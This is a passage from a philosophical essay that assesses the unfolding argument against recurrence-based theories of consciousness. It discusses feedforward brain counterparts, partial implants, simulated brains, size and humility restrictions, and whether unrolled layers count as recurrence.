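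P2 requires only that feedforward counterparts exist, so their logical possibility is enough to make it true. The conclusion needs more than that because it concerns what experiments can show. Suppose the laws of nature prevented every loop-free system from talking like a person. Conversation would then be a reliable sign of loops, and a defender of recurrence would never have to say whether a loop-free talker was conscious. In every real case, the recurrence theory would agree with a rival theory on which only the brain's functions matter. Experiments couldn't show which theory was right, but they also wouldn't give anyone a reason to call the recurrence theory false.

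The argument therefore needs counterparts that the laws of nature allow. Lookup tables don't qualify, so it must use unrolling or some other construction of manageable size. If the laws allowed a counterpart but the universe held too little matter to build it, a theory meant for all physical systems would still have consequences for it, though nobody could ever check them. That case doesn't need to be settled, because the argument can use the unrolled brain instead.

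Whether present technology could build the network matters least. General relativity predicted gravitational waves about a century before anyone detected them, and physicists could work out what the theory implied without a detector. A theory of consciousness likewise has implications for devices that nobody has built. But unlike detecting the waves, building the network wouldn't settle anything if Doerig and colleagues are right, because it would give the same reports as the person.

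Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, draws a further consequence from the physical possibility of an unfolded counterpart. He points out that the counterpart would share a person's beliefs as well as their reports, since beliefs are also functional states. He imagines a machine that randomly either unfolds someone's brain or leaves it alone. Whoever comes out is equally certain of being conscious either way. If integrated information theory is true, that certainty is worthless until someone inspects the brain. But the theory starts from the axiom that one's own experience is the only thing one can be immediately and absolutely sure of.

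This case requires the laws of nature to allow the machine, but it doesn't require anyone to build it. If the laws didn't allow it, a person who knew enough physics could rule out having been unfolded. A copy could run for just ten seconds and still feel certain of something, and at the brain's own density it would take up about 12 cubic metres.

### Why brains have loops if consciousness doesn't need them

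Every creature we confidently call conscious has a brain with many recurrent connections. Doerig and colleagues attribute this to limits on brain size and energy, which favour recurrent networks because they generally need fewer neurons.

Doerig and colleagues also use this point to explain why integrated information theory seems to work in the clinic. A practical stand-in for φ is high in people who are awake and low in people who are in a coma or deep sleep. They suggest that awake brains have high φ because integrating information efficiently is useful, and that efficient processing happens to go with consciousness in humans. φ could then indicate consciousness without being consciousness, much as engine noise shows that a car is running without being what moves it.

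This explanation is plausible, but consciousness could still depend on loops even if evolution favoured them because they save space. The skull-size reply shows only that the presence of loops in every conscious animal is poor evidence for recurrence theories, since we would expect to find loops whether or not consciousness depends on them. But if a network without loops can't produce human behaviour and still fit into a skull, then such behaviour is a reliable sign of loops in anything the size of a brain, which defenders of these theories can try to use in their favour.

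### Replacing part of a brain

Doerig and colleagues also reply that the counterpart needn't be a whole brain. Their main example is the feedforward implant for hearing. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) describe a similar operation on the primary visual cortex, where they say recurrent processing theory locates visual consciousness. The patient behaves as before and reports no difference, so they conclude that the recurrent processing in that region can't be necessary to explain the data.

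Replacing only part of the brain makes the unrolled network smaller. If the sound-processing areas contain 100 million neurons, an unrolled copy that lasts for an hour of hearing tests takes up about five cubic metres at the brain's density. A copy that lasts for 80 years fills a cube 150 metres on a side, so a lifelong implant is impossible unless the activity it replaces fades quickly.

In a footnote, Doerig and colleagues grant that the implant example assumes "a certain level of functional isolation" of the sound system, which may not exist. They say that the argument still works, because one can unfold the whole brain instead. That is true, but they can't use the implant to answer the objection from size if they fall back on a whole-brain copy whenever someone questions the implant.

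The example needs less isolation than the footnote suggests. The sound areas can exchange any number of signals with the rest of the brain, provided that the designer can draw a boundary around them and list everything that crosses it. Usher argues that flexible control of behaviour needs interacting top-down and bottom-up processes. Top-down signals, such as those that direct attention to one voice in a crowd, would reach the implant as inputs, along with those from the ears. The boundary is harder to draw if hormones, electric fields or growing nerve fibres also cross it, but these would be further inputs to list and would not necessarily rule out the design.

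The more serious difficulty is that the patient's brain still has loops that run through the implant. Take a ring of two units:

P(t+1) = Q(t)
Q(t+1) = x(t) OR P(t)

P and Q together form a latch, since a 1 that enters at Q travels round the ring forever. P has no loop inside it. Replacing P with a feedforward device that also copies its input after one step leaves the ring and its behavior unchanged. Similarly, a feedforward implant sends signals to the rest of the brain and receives signals that depend on what it sent.

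The proof that φ is zero doesn't apply here, because the rest of the brain acts on the implant's first layer. The implant may still belong to the conscious whole. But under integrated information theory, the content of an experience depends on the detailed way the parts affect one another. The theory will therefore generally imply that the patient now hears the music differently, or doesn't hear it at all, while insisting that nothing has changed. The dilemma is then about what the patient hears rather than whether the patient is conscious at all.

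For recurrent processing theory, the result depends on which visual areas the implant replaces. If it replaces only the primary visual cortex, higher areas still send signals back to it, and the theory may not predict any loss. If it also replaces the higher visual areas, the exchange that the theory requires between them disappears, and its defenders face the full dilemma when the patient reports seeing a face.

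Doerig and colleagues say that one can scale the example down to the smallest part of the brain that is relevant according to a theory, but that part has to be large enough that, according to the theory, removing its loops would make a difference the patient would notice. If a surgeon replaces only two neurons, the theory may predict a loss too slight for the patient to mention, so a patient who reports no change would be consistent with the theory. The two visual examples suggest that the part must include several connected areas, which is still much less than a whole brain.

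### Small robots

The problem of construction does not arise for small machines. Doerig and colleagues say that unfolding shows how to build two small robots with identical input-output functions, one with loops and one without. Experiments on one robot would support a causal structure theory, while experiments on the other would falsify it. Hanson and Walker's two tollbooths, designed for ordinary table-top electronics, come close to such a pair.

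A robot could even take part in an experiment on consciousness. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, such as a cat and a house, and the viewer's experience switches between them every few seconds. *Hard Criteria* reproduces a model of this switching with only six neurons. At one step per millisecond, an unrolled version would need about 360,000 units for each minute (more if each neuron needs several numbers to describe it), and chips contain billions of transistors. Two robots, one running the recurrent network and the other the unrolled version, could look at the pictures and signal "cat" and "house" at the same moments.

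But Doerig and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that the six-neuron model isn't a model of consciousness. They also say that no data constrain claims about consciousness in small networks, because small networks offer no paradigm cases. By paradigm cases they mean situations, such as rivalry or masking in people, where there is a clear difference between consciously perceiving something and not perceiving it. If so, experiments on the robots neither support nor falsify a theory of consciousness. A defender of integrated information theory can say that one robot has a little experience and the other has none, and nobody has evidence against this.

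The robots, built with present technology, are proof that systems can differ in their loops and still behave the same. But they can't serve as the counterpart in the dilemma, because the robots we can build give no reports that anyone would accept as evidence of consciousness. An unrolled copy that gave such reports would be far too large to build.

### A computer in place of the feedforward network

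The later version of the argument closes much of this gap. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer several critics of the original paper in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. In the version of P2 that Usher and colleagues attribute to them, a computer simulation of a real person's brain controls a robot. Such simulations typically run on serial computers, which carry out one instruction at a time and so aren't wired like a brain. If the robot is indistinguishable from the person in every test, Herzog and colleagues see no grounds for calling one conscious and the other not.

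Most of the limits on unrolling don't apply to the computer. Storing each of the brain's 4.3 × 10¹⁴ connection strengths in one byte takes about 430 terabytes, whether the computer runs for a second or for 80 years. The computer can also learn, because its program can overwrite the stored strengths, and it can reproduce the effects of a lasting injury by setting the lost connections to zero once.

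Speed is more of a problem. A strictly serial machine that handled one connection per nanosecond would need nearly 14 years to produce one second of behaviour. To keep up with a person, the computer has to process about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ connections per second. The largest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, so they could do the arithmetic fast enough, although fetching the numbers from memory would slow them down. But nobody has the data needed to run the computation, which are a map of one person's connections, the strength of each connection, and the state of every neuron at the start.

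The simulation also runs in steps, like an unrolled network, so it matches a living brain only within a margin of error. A forum post, *Is the mind a program?*, distinguishes simulations that a computer on Earth could run at the brain's speed from simulations of arbitrarily high fidelity. Herzog and colleagues need only the first kind, as long as the details it leaves out are too fine to detectably change the probability of each response.

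However, a computer contains loops, because its memory holds values from one step to the next and its processor reads them, changes them and writes them back. This version therefore doesn't apply to everyone the original argument was aimed at.

The dilemma does apply to integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch deny that a computer would be conscious even if it simulated the biophysics of every relevant neuron. They compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer is as real as a brain, but on their theory consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another, regardless of which program it runs. The theory therefore implies different verdicts on the person and the robot even though they behave alike, which is all the dilemma requires.

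The computer isn't a feedforward network, though, so someone has to calculate what the theory implies for its hardware. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small stored-program computer and concludes that the computer could match a simple system's function without matching its experience.

Recurrent processing theory may escape the dilemma. If any return of signals between processing stages is enough for consciousness, both the computer and the network it simulates have such signals, so the theory can count the robot as conscious along with the person. Its defenders face the dilemma only if they insist that the loops must join physical counterparts of the brain's visual areas or consist of living neurons.

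Usher and colleagues object that the new version resembles an older argument with the opposite conclusion. In 1978 Ned Block, who later devised the table-driven machine, imagined each person in China doing the work of one neuron and communicating with the others by telephone. A body they controlled would behave like a normal person's, though perhaps in slow motion. Block doubted that this arrangement would have experiences, and he used that doubt to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the roles they play and not on what plays them. Herzog and colleagues use a similar replacement to defend a functional approach. Usher and colleagues don't regard Block's argument as conclusive, but they would be surprised if the opposite argument were.

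The comparison shows that some people intuitively think the robot isn't conscious. It doesn't show how an experiment could tell the robot from the person, which is the point in dispute. It does remind us that being unable to detect a difference is weaker than having a reason to think there is none.

### Theories limited to systems the size of a brain

A defender can accept all the mathematics and narrow the theory. Since recurrence saves space, the defender might claim only that, among systems about as large, fast and efficient as a brain, the conscious ones have loops. The theory would then not apply to the three-cubic-kilometre copy.

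The size objection works against networks unrolled over long periods. To fit a brain unrolled for 80 years into a skull, each unit would have to fit in a space that holds fewer than a thousand atoms, yet it would need about 5,000 connections. If the brain were unrolled for only an hour, each unit would have room for some 400 million atoms, which isn't obviously impossible. At 0.3 seconds, each unit and its wiring could fill a cube more than three micrometres across. A sliding window of that length could run for decades if the brain's activity faded quickly enough and nothing had to be learnt. A skull-sized counterpart may therefore be possible, but only if it doesn't need lasting memories. Nobody knows whether human behaviour could also be produced by a compact one-way machine whose parts keep their own memory.

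Neither theory explains why size should matter. Physicists restrict Newton's mechanics to speeds well below that of light, and relativity explains why its errors grow as speeds rise. But integrated information theory gives a feedforward network a φ of zero whatever its size, and recurrent processing theory doesn't mention size. If engineers halved the width of their components, a device that had been too large for the restricted theory would come within its scope, and it is hard to see why consciousness should depend on that.

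The restricted theory also predicts little of its own. It implies that anything skull-sized that talks like a person for decades has loops. If that is true, it is a fact about engineering, and it would hold even if loops had nothing to do with consciousness. The restriction protects the theory from a counterexample, but it also makes the theory indistinguishable from its main rival, a theory based on function. Within the restricted range, both theories would imply the same conclusion about every talking system, so no such system could be evidence for one over the other.

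### Theories limited to humans

Usher and colleagues propose a restriction with a better rationale. We are certain only of human consciousness, because each of us knows our own case. We take other people's reports as evidence when we have no reason to suspect deceit, the path from experience to speech is working, and we know the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot fails the last condition, so its reports carry less weight than a person's, even if the words are the same.

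They also cite the human cerebellum, which works in a largely feedforward way and seems to have no particular role in consciousness, although it contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Comparing it with the cortex controls for differences between brains and between species, but not for function, since the two do different work.

Usher and colleagues offer two options for systems unlike us. One is a "humility principle", which limits theories of consciousness to creatures substantially similar to humans. The other is to extrapolate, by analogy or by looking for the best explanation, and accept the risk of error. Under the humility principle, a defender doesn't have to accept either horn of the dilemma, because whether the feedforward copy is conscious doesn't affect the claim that human consciousness depends on loops.

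A theory restricted to humans still makes testable predictions. Disrupting recurrent activity in a volunteer's visual cortex should change what the volunteer sees, and strengthening that activity during dreamless sleep might bring some experience back. If neither happened, there would be reason to doubt the theory.

But disrupting a loop also disrupts its function. If the volunteer stops seeing the picture, the loop may have mattered in itself, or only because it performed a function that something else could have performed. Usher and colleagues anticipate the objection that an experimenter should replace the recurrent circuits with suitable feedforward ones rather than just disrupt them. They reply that the possibility of a conscious feedforward robot bears on consciousness in general, and that their test remains valid for humans.

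This works for a robot but less well for a patient with an implant, who was born human, has a human body and differs from other people only in a few cubic centimetres of cortex (or in a cable to a larger device). If the theory covers the patient, the dilemma returns, and if it doesn't, its defenders have to say why. If their reason is that the implant lacks loops, the theory excludes in advance the only cases that could separate loops from function. Usher and colleagues come close to this experiment when they suggest testing extrapolations by implanting structures that mimic a foreign system into our own brains. They would let the person with the implant judge the result from the inside. That helps only if the person notices a change, and an implant with the same outputs would leave every later judgement as it was.

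Some theories would lose more than others under this restriction. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog ask every theory to say which other systems are conscious, or to explain why only humans can be. To show how hard it is to base such an explanation on ordinary human anatomy, they include a brain scan of a man who lives a normal life with greatly reduced brain volume. They think integrated information theory perhaps meets this demand best, since it gives a number for any system. Under the humility principle it would lose that strength, and Tononi and Koch could no longer say that a simulated brain isn't conscious.

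Integrated information theory also can't be consistently limited to humans. According to the theory, consciousness is integrated information, and an identity can't hold for people but not for robots, any more than water can be H₂O only in Europe. Its defenders can sensibly test the identity on humans first, but they can't limit its implications to them. Defenders of recurrent processing theory can more easily limit their claim, because loops could be how human brains produce consciousness even if something else could produce it in another way. The humility principle suits that modest claim, but not the claim that consciousness requires loops everywhere, which was the target of the unfolding argument.

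### Whether repeated layers count as recurrence

A last objection is that unrolling doesn't remove recurrence at all. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) list features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. They take one of these, which they call algorithmic recurrence, from recurrent processing theory. A system has it if it applies the same operation repeatedly, for example by passing information through layers with the same weights. Physical recurrence is stricter, because signals must return to the same hardware.

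An unrolled network has algorithmic recurrence because each layer is a copy of the same network. If that is the kind of recurrence that matters for consciousness, recurrent processing theory allows the unrolled brain to be conscious, and no longer implies that the person is conscious and the unrolled brain is not.

The dilemma then moves to networks that do the same job without repeating themselves. Some of them are easy to make. The leaky unit from the discussion of fading memory follows the rule h(t) = ½ h(t−1) + x(t), and its unrolled version multiplies the previous layer's signal by ½ every time. The following three layers produce exactly the same final value:

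a = h(0) + 2x(1)
b = ¾ a + 3x(2)
h(3) = ⅙ b + x(3)

The weights on the previous layer are now 1, ¾ and ⅙. With h(0) = 0 and three inputs of 1, the layers give 2, 4.5 and 1.75, while the original gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Only the scale of the state in the layers has changed, since a is twice h(1) and b is three times h(2).

A defender can reasonably reply that this is the same operation in different units, like a calculation that switches from metres to feet halfway through. But a designer can use more elaborate codes that scramble the state differently at each layer, so that no two layers look alike, without making the network enormously larger. The defender then needs a rule for when two layers perform the same operation. If the rule is strict, consciousness depends on which code the designer happened to use, and if it is loose, almost any step-by-step calculation of the brain's states counts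 as recurrent.

Under the generous rule, the only counterparts left are networks that don't go through the original's states at all. For the latch, a single OR gate that reads every input at once is one, and it is smaller than the chain. For a brain, the only general construction of this kind is the lookup table, which the speed of light rules out for horizons as short as a second. Nobody has shown that every other such network would be as large, so the defender can't yet claim that the laws of nature rule out every counterpart. But this is the only version of a recurrence theory for which the size of the network could decide whether the unfolding argument succeeds.

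The theory now concerns the algorithm, the series of steps by which a system gets from input to output, rather than loops in the brain. Usher and colleagues argue that the unfolding argument's reasoning would threaten such theories too, because many algorithms compute the same function. For example, an algorithm can always add a number and subtract it again before starting the real calculation. They take this threat as a sign that the reasoning proves too much.

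Defenders of integrated information theory can't avoid the problem this way, because Tononi and Koch require real physical influence between parts and don't count the program. Kanai and Ma's question of whether it matters that one physical part persists through time also remains open. The recordings behind recurrent processing theory show signals returning to cells that were active a tenth of a second earlier, but they can't show whether the return to those same cells matters or only the repetition of what the cells do.
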